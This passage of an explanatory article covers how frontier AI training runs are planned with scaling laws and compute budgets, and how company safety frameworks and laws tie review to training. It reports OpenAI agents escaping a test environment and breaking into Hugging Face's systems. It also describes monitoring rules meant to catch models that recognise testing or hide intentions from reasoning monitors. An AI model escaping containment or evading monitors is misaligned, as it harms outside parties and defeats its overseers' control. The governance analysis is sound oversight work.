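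Requiring companies to publish this research might lead them to keep their best models and methods out of it, which would make it less useful. AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions. It suggests that auditors could instead check unpublished work and estimate how much it improved the company's models. If the rough estimate of 4% is right, Anthropic would need only slightly more safety compute to meet the starting minimum, so having to publish the work would probably be the bigger change.

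No such requirement applies yet. Six AI and chip companies agreed to internal controls and independent audits in the White House accord of September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Auditors would also lack the records they need. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it would first have to label its jobs consistently for much longer than a week.

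## How the size and timing of a training run are chosen

Before a large training run, engineers train small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict what the large run would achieve. They then propose a budget in FLOP, and a senior executive decides whether and when to start. The curve mostly predicts how well the model will predict text, so the executive has to judge from other evidence whether customers will pay for the model and whether it will be dangerous.

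### Trial runs and the Chinchilla law

Researchers judge a trial run mainly by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. They train a series of models, each with several times the compute of the last, and check whether the loss falls along a smooth curve. If it does, they extend the curve to the largest run they can afford. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Developers also rehearse parts of the final run in what they often call "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI.

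The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, which published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

C = 6ND

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the number of training tokens and C the compute in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error.

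With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best division is the one at which 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more tokens, or:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

DeepMind found that a and b were nearly equal, and in that case the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. The ratio came out at about 20. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP:

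10²⁶ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N ≈ 0.9 trillion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 18 trillion tokens

On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, this run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 70,000 chips would finish it in about six weeks.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives a version of the formula fitted to DeepMind's results on a public collection of web text, with E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and both exponents 0.353. It predicts these losses:

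| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 180 billion | 2.19 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 570 billion | 2.08 |
| 10²⁴ | 92 billion | 1.8 trillion | 2.01 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 920 billion | 18 trillion | 1.93 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above 1.87, so the last tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.03.

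The last row is a very long extrapolation. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the Chinchilla results that other researchers could reconstruct stop at 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Even a run at both limits would have used only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the last row's budget. A company planning a run as large as the last row's would fit its own curve to data from its own, much larger trials.

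Researchers have also found problems with the original fit. For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, an earlier model, one of its methods gave an ideal size of 40 billion parameters and another, applied to different text, gave 73 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the published formula inconsistent with DeepMind's other two methods. However, loss changes little across this range of sizes. With the coefficients above, the ideal model for Gopher's budget has 70 billion parameters and a loss of 2.025, while a 40-billion-parameter model has a loss of 2.028. An error in the slope of the curve would be more serious, because its effect grows as the curve is extrapolated further.

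DeepMind's 2022 scaling law led companies to train smaller models on more text for a given amount of compute. Following OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, developers had built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind calculated that its Gopher model should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. It trained Chinchilla that way, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the 2020 law to the 2022 one was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, with larger gains for larger models.

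### Smaller models trained for longer

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a company that wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many customers also pays to run the model, and a smaller model costs less to run.

With the same coefficients, a model with half the parameters, 0.46 trillion, can match the loss in the last row if it trains on about 45 trillion tokens. That takes 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter more than before. But running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 9.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP on every token it processes for customers. The company recovers the extra training compute after:

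2.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (9.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 27 trillion tokens

A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in four weeks. This explains why companies now train many models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, a practice that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls deliberate overtraining.

The approach has limits. According to the formula, a model with less than about a seventh of the original parameters could never match the larger one's loss, however long it trained. The formula may also overstate the gains from long training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that models trained for extreme lengths keep improving, but more slowly than scaling laws predict. The company also needs 45 trillion tokens of useful text.

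Most leading developers now also use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, according to NVIDIA. The compute needed depends on the 37 billion, while the model's quality depends on both numbers, so a formula with a single parameter count, N, is no longer enough for choosing a model's size.

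### How reinforcement learning scales

The Chinchilla law covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and used to take very little compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with 100,000 chip-hours of RL, 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. RL compute then grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. MLCommons, which runs the industry's standard speed tests for training hardware, added an RL test in its latest round, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

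*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first good public method for forecasting the results of an RL run. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. Every 100 training steps, they measured how often it solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. The whole study, done largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips.

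They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at a ceiling:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)ˢ)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two training methods both start at a pass rate of 20%, with s = 1. The first has a ceiling of 52% and a midpoint of 2,000 chip-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 61% and a midpoint of 4,000. After 2,000 chip-hours the first method is ahead, at 36% against 34%. After 100,000 chip-hours the second is ahead, at 59% against 51%. A company that chose the winner of a short trial would therefore have picked the method that does worse in a long run.

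Khatri and colleagues saw this happen with batch size, the number of problems the model works on between updates. Smaller batches did better early in training but ended up worse. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers combined it with their other improvements.

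They then trained the same model for 100,000 chip-hours and found that a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the first 16,000 hours were enough to predict the result at 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about two percentage points of each other. The larger model also outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, so a company cannot plan its RL budget separately from model size.

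Because these forecasts used the early part of the same run, they can help an executive decide whether to continue a run but are less useful for deciding whether to start one. The study also covered mainly mathematics, while companies increasingly train models on long tasks with software tools, where scoring is slower and less reliable. Even in mathematics, some small-batch runs stopped improving on separate tests while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

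### What a predicted loss leaves out

A model's loss is an average over a large amount of text. A model could become much better at finding security flaws with hardly any change in its loss, because few of the tokens concern security flaws.

Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. Someone testing only whole tasks would see almost no ability at 90% and a great deal at 99%. This applies equally to useful software projects and to cyberattacks.

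GPT-4.5 shows that a training run can meet its forecast and still disappoint. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how test scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, matched or beat that trend. But Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". This is an outsider's inference, though OpenAI's later choices fit it.

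In August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model had reached that level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, the company had already used most of the model's training compute.

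An executive who approves a run based on its predicted loss therefore knows roughly how well the model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. One answer is to approve the money in stages. The first fifth of the $140 million run above would cost $28 million. Staff could then test a saved copy of the model on coding, cyberattacks and whatever else the company cares about before the executive approved more. Good results would not be conclusive, because the model would still be changing and RL would come later. But the executive would learn more from them than from the loss curve, and most of the budget would still be unspent.

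### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the previous one. Transformer estimates that another step of that size would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. Instead, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

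Epoch AI's main explanation is that OpenAI could get more from post-training, the stages after pre-training, which include RL. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made a tripling of post-training compute at least as useful as a tripling of pre-training compute, at a small fraction of the price. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers:

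| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| New reasoning methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training tasks. Post-training takes many trials, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model because the model has to attempt every training task. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

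This account fits the public evidence, but it rests on estimates of both models' compute, and OpenAI has not confirmed its reasons. Lower serving costs may also have mattered, though Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have cut them by training a small model to imitate a large one. It is clearer that OpenAI was not economising overall, since its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

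Epoch AI also argued that the saving could not last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and tripling post-training again would double the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### The largest runs of 2026

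OpenAI's next flagship appears to have confirmed that. The company said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For the first time at OpenAI, other models played a significant part in supervising the training.

OpenAI did not give the run's length or its total FLOP. If 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 90 days at 40% of that speed, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure could easily be half or double that. RL also gets fewer FLOP per chip-hour, because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a much lower utilisation for RL than for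 pre-training.

Before Astra, the largest run with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a July 2026 summary from Epoch AI. xAI now has far more chips, with 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s running at its Colossus 2 site, according to Hardwareluxx. On the assumptions used for Astra, the whole site could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, though no one has reported a single run that used all of it.

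Some of the year's largest planned training runs started late or were paused. OpenAI paused a major RL run in August over cyber risks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

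### One large run or many experiments

A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for one run of that size, 100 runs at 10²⁴ or 10,000 runs at 10²². The smaller runs are worth more if they reveal a better way to train. If a company uses half of its budget on experiments, the experiments have to double the efficiency of the final run to make up for the compute they used, counting only the gains in that model. If it uses 90%, which is close to OpenAI's split in 2024, the experiments have to make the final run ten times as efficient.

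A tenfold gain is more plausible than it sounds because a better method also improves every later model. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla involved more than 400 small runs, and the resulting method was equivalent to up to four times as much compute for everyone who adopted it. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Experiments can therefore justify a large share of the compute budget as long as they keep finding improvements.

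Small trials cannot answer every question, however. Khatri and colleagues stopped their first comparisons at about 4,000 chip-hours because some methods became unstable beyond that point. A company that tests only small models may not find such faults until the expensive run. Large runs also produce models that researchers can use to generate training data and test safety methods. A company has a stronger case for starting the large run when bigger trials no longer lead it to change the design.

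As companies acquire more chips, they have to choose less often between large training runs and experiments. Epoch AI says a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and used roughly half for research and training. Astra's 100,000 chips, if each counts as 2.5 H100s, would have taken less than a third of that half, so OpenAI could do its largest run ever and still have most of its research chips free for experiments.

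The two can still compete for machines at the same site, because a large run works best on chips with very fast connections between them. Lee estimated in December that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027 (*Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). A company that used the Wisconsin site for a single three-month run would forgo several hundred GPT-4-scale runs.

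### When to start and how long to run

A company that starts a run today misses the better chips and methods that will arrive next year. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the longest run worth doing. Algorithms improve about 3 times a year and the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35 times, which together make 4.05. If a company has to fix its chips and methods at the start, a run of d years that ends on a given date achieves an amount of effective training proportional to:

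d × 4.05⁻ᵈ

This is largest when d = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. Training runs for leading models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around 2027, with a plausible range from 2025 to 2029. After that, companies could make runs larger only by using more or faster chips.

The formula also implies that a company gains little from the last few months of training. A six-month run achieves 94% as much as the ideal one, and a three-month run achieves 67%. An executive worried about a rival's release therefore has good reason to stop training well before the limit.

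The arrival of new chips also affects the start date. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and will get another 100,000 in three months. Waiting to use all 200,000 finishes the run sooner only if it would take more than six months on the existing chips. The company would finish even sooner by starting at once and adding the new chips when they arrive, which Epoch AI considers possible with enough engineering work. OpenAI faced a related problem with GPT-4.5, because no single cluster had enough chips. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company had to train across several clusters.

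Competitors tend to release models close together. Axios reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI released Astra. A company that sees a rival about to launch can end pre-training early with little increase in loss. Stopping the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the table after three-quarters of the tokens would raise the predicted loss from 1.932 to 1.935. Engineers have to plan for an early stop, because they normally reduce the size of the model's updates gradually towards a fixed end date, and a run that stops before they have done so produces a worse model than the formula predicts. Cutting RL short is riskier when the pass rate is still rising steeply, because a few more weeks could bring a large share of the total gain.

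## Rules that tie safety review to training

A safety review of a new model can happen before training, during training, before employees use the model for real work, or before customers get it. Rules written since 2023 cover each of these stages to some extent, but none of the main rules requires a company to show that a model will be safe before ordering the chips to train it.

### What a reviewer can still change

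The 10²⁶ FLOP run from the previous section would cost about $140 million. Before training, reviewers know the planned compute, the predicted loss and how earlier models behaved. They have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, but if they refuse approval, the company can use all $140 million of machine time for something else. During training, reviewers can test saved copies of the model, and if they stop the run, the company saves the money it has not yet spent.

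The review before internal use takes place when employees want the model to write code and run experiments on company systems. A company may use a model this way for months before releasing it, including to help build the next one. Reviewers know most about the model just before release. They can restrict what customers do with it or block its release, but by then the company has spent the $140 million, and blocking release would also mean losing the expected sales.

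A safety review held only at release does not affect the decision to spend compute on training, and it comes too late to prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training is part of the research stage, so both reviews come after a training run has started. OpenAI has separate rules for the run itself.

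### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months.

Effective compute is the amount of compute a company would have needed to get the same performance with its old training methods. If a company triples both its compute and the efficiency of its methods in a year, its effective compute rises ninefold. Growing steadily at that rate, it would reach the fourfold trigger in about seven and a half months.

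Anthropic chose the fourfold interval between tests to work with a safety buffer. It wanted its tests to detect warning signs once a model reached one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 24 units of effective compute, so that warning signs appear from 4 units. In the worst case, engineers test just below 4 units, find nothing, and test again just below 16 units. The second test detects the warning signs, and the company can still increase effective compute by half before the model becomes dangerous.

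OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests after every doubling. In the same example, OpenAI's engineers would find the warning signs just below 8 units and have much more time to respond. In its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase, so its engineers might test just below 4 units and then not again until almost 24.

The arithmetic depends on a buffer that nobody knew how to measure reliably. Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses in a log of policy changes. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round finished three days late. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer and extended the three-month limit to six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training, because its teams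 had to rush to meet the shorter limit.

Besides requiring tests, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. A test during a training run could therefore have stopped it.

### The end of the unconditional pause

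In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The July version (2026) restates the reason, which is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

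Critics reply that the old text read as an unconditional promise, which it did, and that Anthropic could have made it conditional from the start if that was what it meant. Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one company would achieve little, but it changed the promise before facing the situation in which keeping it was supposed to be harmful. A promise that the company can withdraw when competition gets harder also gives its competitors less reason to make similar promises.

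Stelling and colleagues found a related problem in their study of twelve frameworks. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors', so standards could decline across the industry while each company truthfully said it was no worse than the others.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do.

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
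- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with weak safeguards. Both also take effect late, because a model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. In the ninefold example above, doubling the pace would mean effective compute rises 81-fold in a year.

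In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version it went slightly further, saying that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. This leaves the decision to management, whereas under the 2023 promise the company would have made it in advance.

The current policy replaces the fourfold trigger with a published Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers released models and some models used inside the company, but need not cover models still in training. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

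The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve relevant model development decisions and check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. Anthropic does not mention compute contracts, though a reviewer could reasonably ask whether a large compute order leaves the company enough money to delay a model.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has distinguished release from further training since its first version. Zvi Mowshowitz praised this distinction at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, a model with a High capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

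The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

A capability trigger is tied to the danger itself, but staff have to find the capability before the trigger takes effect. OpenAI found preliminary evidence of a Critical capability in Astra after training had begun. It now requires stricter controls if a model might have such a capability. After deciding on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have one, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of the model's inference with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It already required monitoring of RL training and tests with tools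 for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

Following rules like these takes compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between jobs. If a company spends $100 million having a model attempt training tasks, monitoring would cost about $20 million more. If the budget leaves this out, managers will be tempted to monitor less when the run goes over budget.

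OpenAI also requires an alignment test before broader internal use of Astra. The test can block that use, but it doesn't determine whether a training run starts.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

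Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for AI usually rely on one or more of three arguments: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first is hard to make before a large training run, because the run is meant to give the model new abilities. The case then depends mostly on whether the company can contain and monitor the model, and on how the model has behaved so far.

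OpenAI wants several senior leaders to review each safety case, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include the research head or vice-president responsible for the run, a safety leader and the chief scientist. Each would have a veto, so the research leader could not outvote the safety leader. In their performance reviews, the leaders in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case and any incidents. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, so the veto depends on the chief executive keeping independent-minded people in those jobs.

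The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical rules. Under these rules, a company should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which that recognition blocks further progress. The systems that score a model's answers should not see its written reasoning, because the model might then learn to hide bad intentions from the monitors that read that reasoning. The run should also pause if an urgent alert goes unanswered.

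The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could complete a very large pre-training run before the guidelines applied. OpenAI has begun putting them into practice but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it described safety cases as a process it had introduced. It has not published a completed safety case for a large run, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviewers are.

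### Google DeepMind, Meta and a comparison

Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Its tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a relevant level, the September 2025 version requires a safety case before an external launch. It also requires one before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. Neither requirement applies to the start of a training run.

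Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta must stop developing a model if it would be uniquely useful for carrying out one of the catastrophes the framework describes and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If the model would help significantly without being enough on its own, Meta may keep developing it but cannot release it. These are clear rules about training, but a model as dangerous as one already on the market might not count as "uniquely" useful.

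| Rule | Trigger | Stage | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | Training and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model in use | Internal use and release | The same two; sometimes the board and the Trust too |
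| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Release at High; development too at Critical | Chief executive or his appointee |
| OpenAI training guidelines, 2026 | Any frontier RL run | Before the run continues | Several senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Alert that a critical capability level is near | Release and some internal use | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
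| Meta, 2025 | High or critical risk | Release at high; development too at critical | A leadership team |

The rules are less firm than they look in the table. Most companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI has proposed that each reviewer should have a veto, which would partly clarify this. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, and its board approved each change after consulting the Trust.

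### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute to train it. Systemic risk means risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP knows it will reach the threshold when it approves the budget, so the duty to notify applies during planning. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval and can start the run without waiting for a reply. The Commission can demand changes to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or recall a model on the European market, but it has no clear power to refuse permission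 for a training run outside the EU, such as one in Texas.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though each company defines acceptable risk for itself. They can use training compute, among other measures, to decide when to run lighter tests. Their boards or top managers must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power. Of these public rules, this requirement comes closest to addressing the compute budget, but it sets no minimum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

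California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and RL. It covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use that much compute, even if the model isn't finished. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but the law doesn't require such a review before training.

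SB 53 can make the promises in a company's own safety framework legally binding. A developer that breaks them can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A single fine would add less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million training run.

Companies can also keep their strictest promises out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade human oversight. It does not include OpenAI's training guidelines, and it is doubtful that a regulator could enforce them. A company that wants a training rule to be enforceable in court could put it in the compliance document.

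OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor their most advanced models during training and testing. The change would extend the law to training but would not let the state block a training run. OpenAI has a commercial reason to support the change, because it would also require competitors to pay for monitoring that OpenAI already does.

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not from training it or using it internally. Legislators later agreed to replace most of that version with terms close to California's.

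| Public rule | Planning | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice once a developer knows it will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties to test and reduce risk, but no approval | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| EU Code of Practice | Oversight of resources for risk management | Continue only if the company judges the risk acceptable | The same test |
| SB 53 | None, although the definition includes intended compute | The company must follow its own published framework | Report on the model; review before extensive internal use too |
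| RAISE Act | None | The company must follow its own published framework | Report on the model |
| White House accord | None | Depends on each company's internal controls | Depends on each company's internal controls |

The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement between the president and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company adopts a training rule like OpenAI's, an auditor could still check whether the reviewers signed before the run continued and whether any of them had ever refused to sign.

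### How well compute tracks danger

Compute is a convenient trigger because a company has to plan it in advance and nobody has to test the model to know whether the rules apply. Engineers can estimate a run's compute from the number of chips, their speed and the expected length of the run, and a regulator can check that estimate against electricity use and payments to suppliers. On the rough estimate of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, Astra's run would have passed the European threshold after 27 hours and the Californian one after 11 days.

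The threshold shows only that a model is large, however. DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, its pre-training took:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with a third of the compute set by the European threshold and a thirtieth of that set by the Californian one. It then used a small amount of reinforcement learning to turn the model into R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding in January 2025. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many thresholds failed to cover such reasoning models, which were clearly among the most advanced but used too little training compute to qualify.

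Counting RL compute, as California does, helps only a little when a small amount of RL produces a large gain. Compute used after training can also increase risk without adding to training compute. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a certain system, and each attempt is independent, someone who lets it try 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a model equivalent to a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2026 will need only about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 and will no longer fall under SB 53. Cheaper chips will also bring more small companies over the threshold, which concerns Ball. He would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models and examine everything they develop, including models they use only internally. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue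 test, but a well-funded start-up with no sales can train a very large model and face only the lighter duties.

These faults matter less if a rule uses compute only to decide when tests must happen. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required a test after a fourfold rise in compute, and a pause only if the result was bad and safeguards were missing. If the trigger was too sensitive, the company lost some staff and machine time, whereas an equally crude threshold for banning runs would have stopped it from training a model.

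OpenAI has suggested a different measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, with companies showing that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. The limits would be based on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss from the previous section:

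perplexity = e^loss

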